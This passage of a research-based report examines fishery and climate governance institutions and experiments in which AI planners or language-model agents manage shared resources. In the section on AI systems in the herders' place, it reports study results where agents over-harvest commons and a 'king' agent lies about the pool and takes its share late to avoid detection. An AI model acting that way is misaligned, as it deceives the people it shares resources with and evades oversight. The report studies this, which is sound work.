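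Russia is also the only party to have faced a real penalty. NEAFC capped the Russian catch in international waters at 1,495 tonnes, half a per cent of the total, from 28 August 2026. Other members may not refuel boats carrying fish caught above that limit or take fish from them at sea, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026) reported that the EU, Britain and Iceland also closed their ports to such boats. A NEAFC member that objects to a measure doesn't have to follow it, so penalties that work through other countries' ports and tankers are more useful than the cap itself.

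The seven parties agreed more easily on a penalty for the one that was already isolated than on limits for themselves. Nobody has closed ports to Norwegian or EU boats for exceeding their share. Doing so would be expensive because the coastal states sell one another fish and grant access to one another's waters.

In September 2026 ICES estimated the mackerel stock at 3.2 million tonnes and raised its catch advice for 2027 to 352,938 tonnes, slightly more than double the advice for 2026. *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026), from Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet, explains that the stock had moved just above the limit, which makes a big difference to the advice. The 2027 advice is still 11 per cent below the expected catch for 2026, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026).

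Mackerel catches fell by almost half, which surely helped the stock, but the fleets still caught more than twice the advised amount, and a lower catch would have left more fish. Ian Gatt, who chairs a Scottish industry group, was too generous when he told Strong (2026), in *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*, that the improvement vindicated the states' decision on the 2026 total. He also said that an agreement on shares among all the coastal states was still essential.

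The states are cooperating on matters other than the shares. In June 2026 Britain, Norway, Iceland, Greenland and the Faroes jointly asked for ICES's *Technical service regarding the impacts of different rebuilding Harvest Control Rules* (2026), which would help them choose a rule for setting the total catch each year. The EU did not join the request. Such a rule would be useful, but the states have had good advice on the total for decades. They lack somebody whose decision on the shares they would all accept.

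### The newest bodies and what they can compel

Governments have given themselves three new instruments since 2025. The first is the World Trade Organization's (WTO) Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, which took effect on 15 September 2025 after two-thirds of members had accepted it. It bans subsidies for boats that fish illegally, for fishing in unregulated parts of the high seas, and for fishing overfished stocks unless the government is taking measures to rebuild them.

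Paniagua and Rayamajhee (2023), in *Governing the Global Fisheries Commons*, predicted that a WTO consensus would probably remain "a purely symbolic gesture" because it would lack the support of the people who fish. They see overfishing as many linked problems at different levels, which a single global rule cannot solve. The agreement is stronger than they expected in one way, because a country that wins a WTO case can put tariffs on the loser's goods, which is the kind of trade penalty Nordhaus wanted.

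A government that loses a case can avoid the penalty by appealing, unless both sides have agreed on another route. The WTO's appeal body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States has blocked new appointments, so the ruling stays suspended. The agreement also leaves out most fuel and boat-building subsidies. If members don't agree on wider rules within four years of the agreement taking effect, it will lapse unless they decide to keep it.

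The high seas treaty, which took effect on 17 January 2026, covers the nearly two-thirds of the ocean outside national waters. Its members can create protected areas there by a three-quarters vote if they cannot reach consensus. This is an advance on the climate conferences, where one determined group can block decisions. But a member can opt out of a protected area on certain grounds, each state polices only its own ships, and the compliance committee cannot punish anyone. Regional bodies such as NEAFC still set fishing limits, and the treaty must not undermine them.

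The third is a legal opinion. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's highest court, unanimously advised that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. It said that a country's pledge under the Paris Agreement must represent its highest possible ambition, and that a state that breaches its duties may have to end the breach and compensate those it has harmed. Because some of these duties come from general international law, leaving the Paris Agreement doesn't end them.

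The opinion binds nobody directly, and the court can rule on a dispute between states only if both have accepted its authority. In 1995, for example, Canadian officers seized a Spanish trawler, the *Estai*, just outside Canada's 200-mile fishing zone, and Spain sued. Canada had anticipated such a case and had excluded it the year before from the disputes it would let the court judge, so in 1998 the court ruled that it could not hear the case.

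After the failed shipping talks in December 2026, the Tuvaluan minister Simon Kofe said his country would consider "taking the fight elsewhere", including to the ICJ. Neither Saudi Arabia nor the United States has made a general commitment to accept the court's jurisdiction, so Tuvalu would need a treaty that let the court hear a case against them, or would have to sue another state. Even if Tuvalu won, the judgment might not be enforced. When the court ruled against the United States in 1986 for supporting rebels in Nicaragua, Nicaragua asked the UN Security Council to enforce the judgment, and the United States vetoed the resolution.

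The opinion may have more force in national courts, which governments usually obey. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the Netherlands to cut its emissions to at least 25 per cent below the 1990 level by the end of 2020. The government brought in extra measures, including a lower daytime speed limit on motorways, and narrowly met the target, partly because the pandemic reduced emissions.

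## What AI systems have achieved as rule-setters in experiments

The evidence on whether an AI system could do better than these institutions comes from games and computer models. Researchers have trained AI planners to hand out a shared resource, tested some of them on thousands of paid volunteers, and put AI systems in the herders' position.

### A manager for a field of flowers

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most thorough test, in which almost 5,000 people in Britain and the United States played online in groups of four (*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, 2025).

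Each group shares a pool of up to 200 units, which the screen shows as flowers in a field. In every round a "manager" offers each player part of the pool. The player keeps some of the offer as earnings and returns the rest, which grows by 40 per cent on its way back. If e is a player's offer and c is what that player returns,

next pool = pool − (sum of all e) + 1.4 × (sum of all c), up to a maximum of 200

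An empty pool never recovers. If the manager offers each of the four players 50 units and everyone returns five-sevenths of that, the 143 units returned grow back to 200, and each player can keep about 14 units every round indefinitely. But a player who returns one unit adds 1.4 to the pool, and if the manager splits the pool equally, only 0.35 of that comes back to the player in the next round. The other three get the rest, and the player has to trust them to return some of it.

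The researchers tried a family of simple rules for the manager, which all use the same formula. If R is the size of the pool,

offer = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (the player's share of everything returned last round)

When w is 1, every player gets an equal offer, even one who returned nothing. When w is 0, offers are proportional to what each player returned, which punishes free riders but permanently cuts off anyone who returns nothing once. A player who supplies a tenth of the returns gets a tenth of the next pool, and keeps getting a tenth as long as everyone returns the same fraction of their offer.

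The AI planner had to find its own rule. Koster and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. They recorded 537 games in which people played under various simple rules and an early version of the planner.
2. They trained neural networks to imitate those people. Each network received what a player could see (the offers, the last round's returns and the size of the pool) and predicted how much the player would return.
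3. They let another network, the planner, divide the pool among four of these imitation players over and over again. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network towards whatever raises its score. The score was the total that all four players kept over 40 rounds.
4. They froze the planner and tested it on new people.

In the first experiment, 40 groups played under each rule:

| | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players still in |
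|---|---|---|
| Equal offers (w = 1) | 5% | 5% |
| Half and half (w = 0.5) | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional offers (w = 0) | 60% | 0% |
| AI planner | 65% | about 36% |

Koster and colleagues report that players kept about 150 per cent more under the planner than under proportional offers, the best of the simple rules. The amounts players kept were also more equal. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1, was just over 0.2 with the planner and just under 0.4 with proportional offers. The planner had a smaller advantage in keeping everybody in the game, which it did in about 14 groups out of 40, compared with 12 under the half-and-half rule.

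### What the planner learned

When the pool was nearly full, the planner shared it out fairly equally. When the pool was low, it favoured players who had returned the most. When players kept too much, it cut them off, usually for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer that tended to bring them back. The lasting communities that Ostrom studied also began with small penalties.

A neural network's rule is hard to explain to the people who live under it, so Koster and colleagues wrote a simple imitation of it. They kept the formula above but let w depend on the size of the pool, as w = (R/200)²². The power of 22 worked best in simulations. It makes offers almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full. If three players returned equal amounts last round and the fourth returned nothing, the rule gives these offers:

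| Size of the pool | Offer to the free rider | Offer to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.3 | 53 |
| 180 | 4 | 59 |
| 190 | 15 | 58 |
| 200 | 50 | 50 |

Free riders therefore come back only once the group has enough resources to support them. In a second experiment, groups under this rule earned as much as groups under the AI planner and shared the earnings more equally. The researchers then retrained the planner on data from 990 games. In a third experiment, with 80 groups under each system, groups under the new planner earned slightly more than those under the simple rule, but again shared the earnings less equally.

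Players clearly preferred the simple rule, rating it as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play under it again. This may partly reflect the instructions, which explained how the simple rule worked but described the AI planner only by its aim, which was for all players to make as much money as possible. People may well prefer a manager whose reasons they can check to one whose good intentions they are asked to trust.

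The experiment's most useful product may therefore be a rule that a cooperative could write on a noticeboard and apply without an AI. Koster and colleagues similarly describe machine learning as a way to inform human policymakers without replacing them.

### Players who learn to cheat the planner

The method depends on the imitation players behaving like real ones, and here they did, closely predicting the results of all the early experiments, including those for rules they had never seen. But people change their behaviour once they understand a rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a warning from Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues' review of this kind of research, *Deep mechanism design* (2025), that models of people trained by imitation are unreliable against opponents who expect to be modelled.

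The simple rule shows how a player might exploit this. Suppose three players always return 80 per cent of their offers and the fourth never returns anything. If the pool starts full, the rule offers the free rider about 50, 1, 11, 37, 4 and 33 units over six rounds, or 136 in all, while each of the others keeps about 66. The other three keep refilling the pool, and each time it is nearly full the rule makes large offers to the free rider again.

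The other three would probably get fed up and return less. Koster and colleagues also found some evidence that experience helps. In a fourth experiment, groups played three games in a row, and their earnings rose from the first game to the third under the retrained planner but fell under proportional offers. But three games give players perhaps an hour of practice, while fishing companies have had decades to study their quota rules and can hire lawyers.

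### Who chose the goal?

The researchers scored the planner on the total that players kept over 40 rounds. They didn't ask for equality, which came about largely because players who are shut out can't help refill the pool. The score also gave no value to anything left in the pool after the fortieth round, so a planner trained this way has no reason to save anything for a later group. The players didn't know when the game would end, which hid the problem. If a ministry set a fishery planner the same kind of goal, the planner would have no reason to leave fish for people born after the last year the goal covered.

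Three years earlier, much the same team had tried to avoid choosing the goal themselves by training a planner to win votes (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022, *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*). Four players received money in each of ten rounds, and one player usually received more than the other three. They could put some of it into a common fund, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6. A rule then determined each player's share of the fund. After playing under two rival rules, the players voted on which one to use in a final, paid round.

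The AI's rivals were three familiar ideas of fairness:

| Rule | How it pays out the fund | Players who preferred the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal amounts to everyone | 66% |
| Libertarian | In proportion to what each player put in | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the fraction of their money each player put in | 55% |

The AI's rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, so a poor player who put in 2 coins out of 2 did better than a rich player who put in 2 out of 10. But it paid almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half of what they had. The researchers also trained 61 former players for about an hour to act as referees and paid them £2 for every vote they won, but 62 per cent of new players preferred the AI.

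The team trained another planner on simulated players who only maximised their own earnings, and it did worse than the one trained on data from real people. When players started with unequal amounts, this planner gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, although the rich player supplied much of the money. The rich player soon stopped contributing, and everyone earned less, including the poorer players. Players voted for the planner trained on human behaviour over this one by 57 per cent to 43.

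When an AI is trained to win votes, somebody still has to decide who votes and how to count the votes. Koster and Balaguer acknowledge that their method could favour a majority over a minority, and the votes suggest that it did so to some extent. In groups with unequal starting money, fewer than a third of the richest players preferred the AI's rule to the libertarian one. In the most unequal groups, the AI's rule had no advantage over the liberal egalitarian one, winning 47 per cent of the vote. A planner that has to win votes also gives the future as little weight as the voters do.

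The players never learned that an AI had designed one of the rules. The paper leaves open whether people would trust AI to design rules, and it states that its results don't support "AI government".

### Simulated economies and simulated countries

Other planners have governed only simulated people. *LLM Economist* (2025) used a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to set income taxes for simulated workers, who then decided how much to work. At its best, the planner reached 84.9 per cent of the highest possible welfare. When tax years were short, welfare stayed below 65 per cent of the maximum, because the workers had not finished adapting to one set of rates before the next arrived. This is a useful warning, since speed is the main selling point of such a planner.

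*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) put a planner like Koster's in charge of simulated players who interact only with their neighbours in a network. Here too, the researchers could reduce the planner's policy to simple rules based on how much of the resource was left and how many neighbours a player had.

Climate negotiation is harder to simulate, because no planner can allocate emissions among governments. The best-known attempt is RICE-N, which Tianyu Zhang, Andrew Williams and colleagues published in 2022. It adapts a model by William Nordhaus, who proposed the climate club. AI agents run 27 invented regions, and each learns by reinforcement to benefit its own region. Every five years, each region decides how much to save, how much to cut emissions, what to trade and what tariffs to charge. The model then calculates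 the effects on the region's economy and on global temperature.

Researchers can then change the treaty rules and let the agents learn again. In one version, each region tells every other region how much it would cut and how much it wants that region to cut in return, and the other region accepts or refuses. A region must cut at least as much as the most demanding deal it has accepted requires. Regions that can make such deals cut more than regions that can't negotiate.

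Comparing ways of bargaining in the model takes far fewer resources than holding a series of climate conferences. But the software enforces the deals by removing any choice that would break one. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol when it was about to miss its target, an option that simulated regions don't have in this version. The results are therefore evidence about which bargaining rules get countries to make bigger promises, and much weaker evidence about whether countries keep them. RICE-N also has no world authority, since the researchers set the treaty rules and the regions decide everything else.

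### Planning for people who are not there

In all these experiments, the players themselves benefit from a healthy pool. In *Climate Change, Intergenerational Fairness, and the Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Oliver Hauser, an economist who worked on both DeepMind studies, considers the harder case where, as with Gardiner's generations, the people who gain from restraint come later and can't reciprocate. The penalties and generous second offers that Koster's planner learned work only on people who will still be playing in the next round.

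Hauser thinks AI could take part in a dilemma alongside people, as a reliable cooperator, or design the rules as a social planner. Among other directions for future research, he proposes applying a planner to a dilemma between generations. One technical obstacle is that researchers can train imitation players on living people, but they have no data on how people in 2100 will behave or what they will want, so somebody would have to decide what the planner should assume on their behalf.

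Hauser also worries about the electricity that AI uses. If each country or company benefits from its own AI while everyone shares the extra emissions, developing AI to solve climate change is a collective-action problem too. He is sceptical of waiting for technology in general, since people who would rather not pay now can use the promise of a future breakthrough as an excuse.

### AI systems in the herders' place

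An AI that uses a resource can overuse it much as people do. Since 2024, researchers have put groups of language models in charge of simulated fisheries and pastures, and most of the early groups ruined the resource. Several 2026 studies examine why.

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of the same AI model a shared energy reserve. The reserve refills fastest when it is half full, like the fish stock in Clark's model. Each agent had to keep its own electricity running throughout the simulation, and the agents couldn't communicate. The instructions mentioned that drawing heavily on the reserve would reduce everyone's supply later, but didn't ask the agents to protect it.

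Together, the four agents needed 11 kilowatt-hours from the reserve each round. When the reserve could replace at least that much, they kept it healthy. When it could replace at most 9.2, they drained it in 29 of 30 runs, though they could have saved it by switching off some appliances or contributing more of their daytime surplus. Nearly all the resulting shortages came in the second half of the run and fell on the same agents.

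The researchers also calculated what ideal decision-makers would have done. A planner acting for all four users with a discount factor of 0.95 a round would have saved the reserve. So would four purely selfish users with the same discount factor, because each would have wanted electricity later. The models behaved like selfish users with a discount factor of about 0.90 to 0.92. They may not have actually discounted the future this way, since poor planning or a misunderstanding of how the reserve refills would look the same. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that AI is patient by nature. More reasoning effort helped one of the three models a great deal and the other two not at all.

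Group size matters for AI agents, as Olson said it does for people. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies for games like the herders', some from selfish instructions and some from public-spirited ones. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whoever was earning more. In a game where users harvested a shared resource, groups of 4 achieved 91 per cent of the possible welfare and groups of 64 achieved 15 per cent. In the groups of 64, about four-fifths of the users ended up with strategies that a model had written from selfish instructions.

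### Putting one AI in charge

Two studies gave a single AI agent power over the others. In both, that agent was also one of the users, so neither study tested an outside authority.

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four equal agents drew on a shared pool of $120. Whatever was left doubled each round, up to $120. Five of the six models in the main comparison kept the pool going for all twelve rounds every time. Borah then made one agent a king, who moved last and could take as much of the remainder as it liked. Only GPT-4o still always kept the pool going. Four other models never did, and one of them, GPT-4o-mini, emptied the pool in the first or second round.

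In a further version, the king could also lie to the others about how much was left, and survival fell again. In the surviving runs that Borah looked at closely, the king took little until the last round and then took a large share, which a trial period would not have caught.

In the other study, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents shared a lake, and each had to catch seven fish per round or drop out. They could propose laws as short computer programs, which took effect if a majority voted for them. The laws could cap catches, fine agents, move savings around or exile a member. A run counted as a success if it lasted twelve rounds and nobody starved, even if the group had exiled someone.

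| | Runs that lasted with nobody starving |
|---|---|
| Plentiful fish, no laws | 52.5% |
| Plentiful fish, laws by majority vote | 75% |
| Too few fish, no laws | 0% |
| Too few fish, laws by majority vote | 2.5% |
| Too few fish, one agent can pass laws alone | 15% |
| Too few fish, agents reason at length | 27.5% |
| Too few fish, shared savings of 100 at the start | 27.5% |

The improvement with plentiful fish could be due to chance, after allowing for the number of comparisons. With too few fish, the lake could eventually feed only four of the five agents, so they had to exile someone or find food elsewhere. They often proposed exile but nearly always voted it down. The dictator could pass laws easily but still failed in 34 of 40 runs. Groups with shared savings did better, and ten of them kept all five members to the end. Compensating agents for losses worked better than deciding who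 should bear them, as it does with countries that would lose from a climate deal.

Rehm then presented one law in different ways on the ballot. The law received 8 per cent of votes when the preview named the agent it would exile at once, and 55 per cent when the same exile would happen in some later round. In another test, a one-sentence change in framing raised the share of agents willing to approve their own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent. An AI that decides who must give something up could be impartial between the parties and still give a different answer if an official rephrased the question.

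Most of these agents were small, cheap or older models, and more capable ones may do better. Many also had prompts instructing them to look after themselves, which a designer wouldn't tell a planner to do. The results show that an AI isn't automatically far-sighted or fair, but they don't show that an AI authority would plunder a fishery.

### Would people accept an AI ruler?

Public opinion depends a great deal on how much power the AI would have. It could advise, rule, or take a role in between, dividing up something specific under rules that people have set. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 American adults which tasks AI should have a role in. Most accepted a role in forecasting the weather or finding fraud, but about six in ten said it should have no role in deciding how to govern the country.

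People are more open to AI dividing up money. In an experiment that Marina Chugunova and Wolfgang Luhan published in 2024, people in Britain and Germany chose whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute their earnings. More than 60 per cent picked the algorithm, but participants were less satisfied with its decisions than with a human's and thought them less fair.

In a 2021 survey, IE University in Spain asked people in eleven European countries about cutting the number of members of parliament and giving the seats to an algorithm. Fifty-one per cent were in favour, though a large majority in Britain was against. Because the proposal would remove some politicians, the result probably reflects annoyance with them as well as faith in algorithms. Two years earlier, only a quarter of Europeans surveyed by IE were in favour of letting AI make important decisions about running their country.

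In 2020, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people to judge different ways of settling the European Union's budget. Respondents rated an AI that decided alone as the least legitimate in every respect. They rated an AI that advised politicians about as highly as politicians on their own, except that they thought it gave citizens less of a say. All these surveys and experiments predate the AI systems of 2026, and nobody in them had lived under an AI's decisions. Stockholm's drivers changed their minds about a traffic charge after paying it for seven months, and experience with an AI allocator could also change opinion, in either direction.

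### What the games leave out

The stakes in Koster's game were much smaller than those for Newfoundland's fishers, who gave up their living. One unit was worth 0.8 pence, so a player with an offer of 50 units gave up about 29 pence by returning the sustainable amount.

Players also couldn't take anything that the manager hadn't offered. Fishers can go out at night, and a government that dislikes its share of the mackerel can set its own quota, as several did. Koster and colleagues note that their game differs from the usual commons problem in this respect, and suggest thinking of the offers as quotas. Nobody could exceed these quotas, unlike those in the mackerel fishery. The manager also knew the size of the pool and what everyone had returned, whereas Canada's scientists greatly overestimated the number of cod.

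Players in these games could not leave for a better manager, lobby the one they had, or campaign to change the rules. Bełchatów's miners would vote against a planner that closed their mine, and a Saudi delegation would block it. The voting in the 2022 study comes closest to politics, but players could choose only between two finished rules, neither of which threatened anybody's job.

The experimental design removed the second-order problem of establishing and paying for an enforcer. Software handled enforcement at no cost, so no player had to help pay for the manager. Players accepted the manager because they had signed up for a paid study, and its decisions took effect because the researchers ran the server.

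No one can say how much these results matter until an AI planner has worked in places where people can refuse it. Koster and colleagues suggest starting where mistakes would do little harm, with queues in an amusement park or rewards for contributors to an online community.
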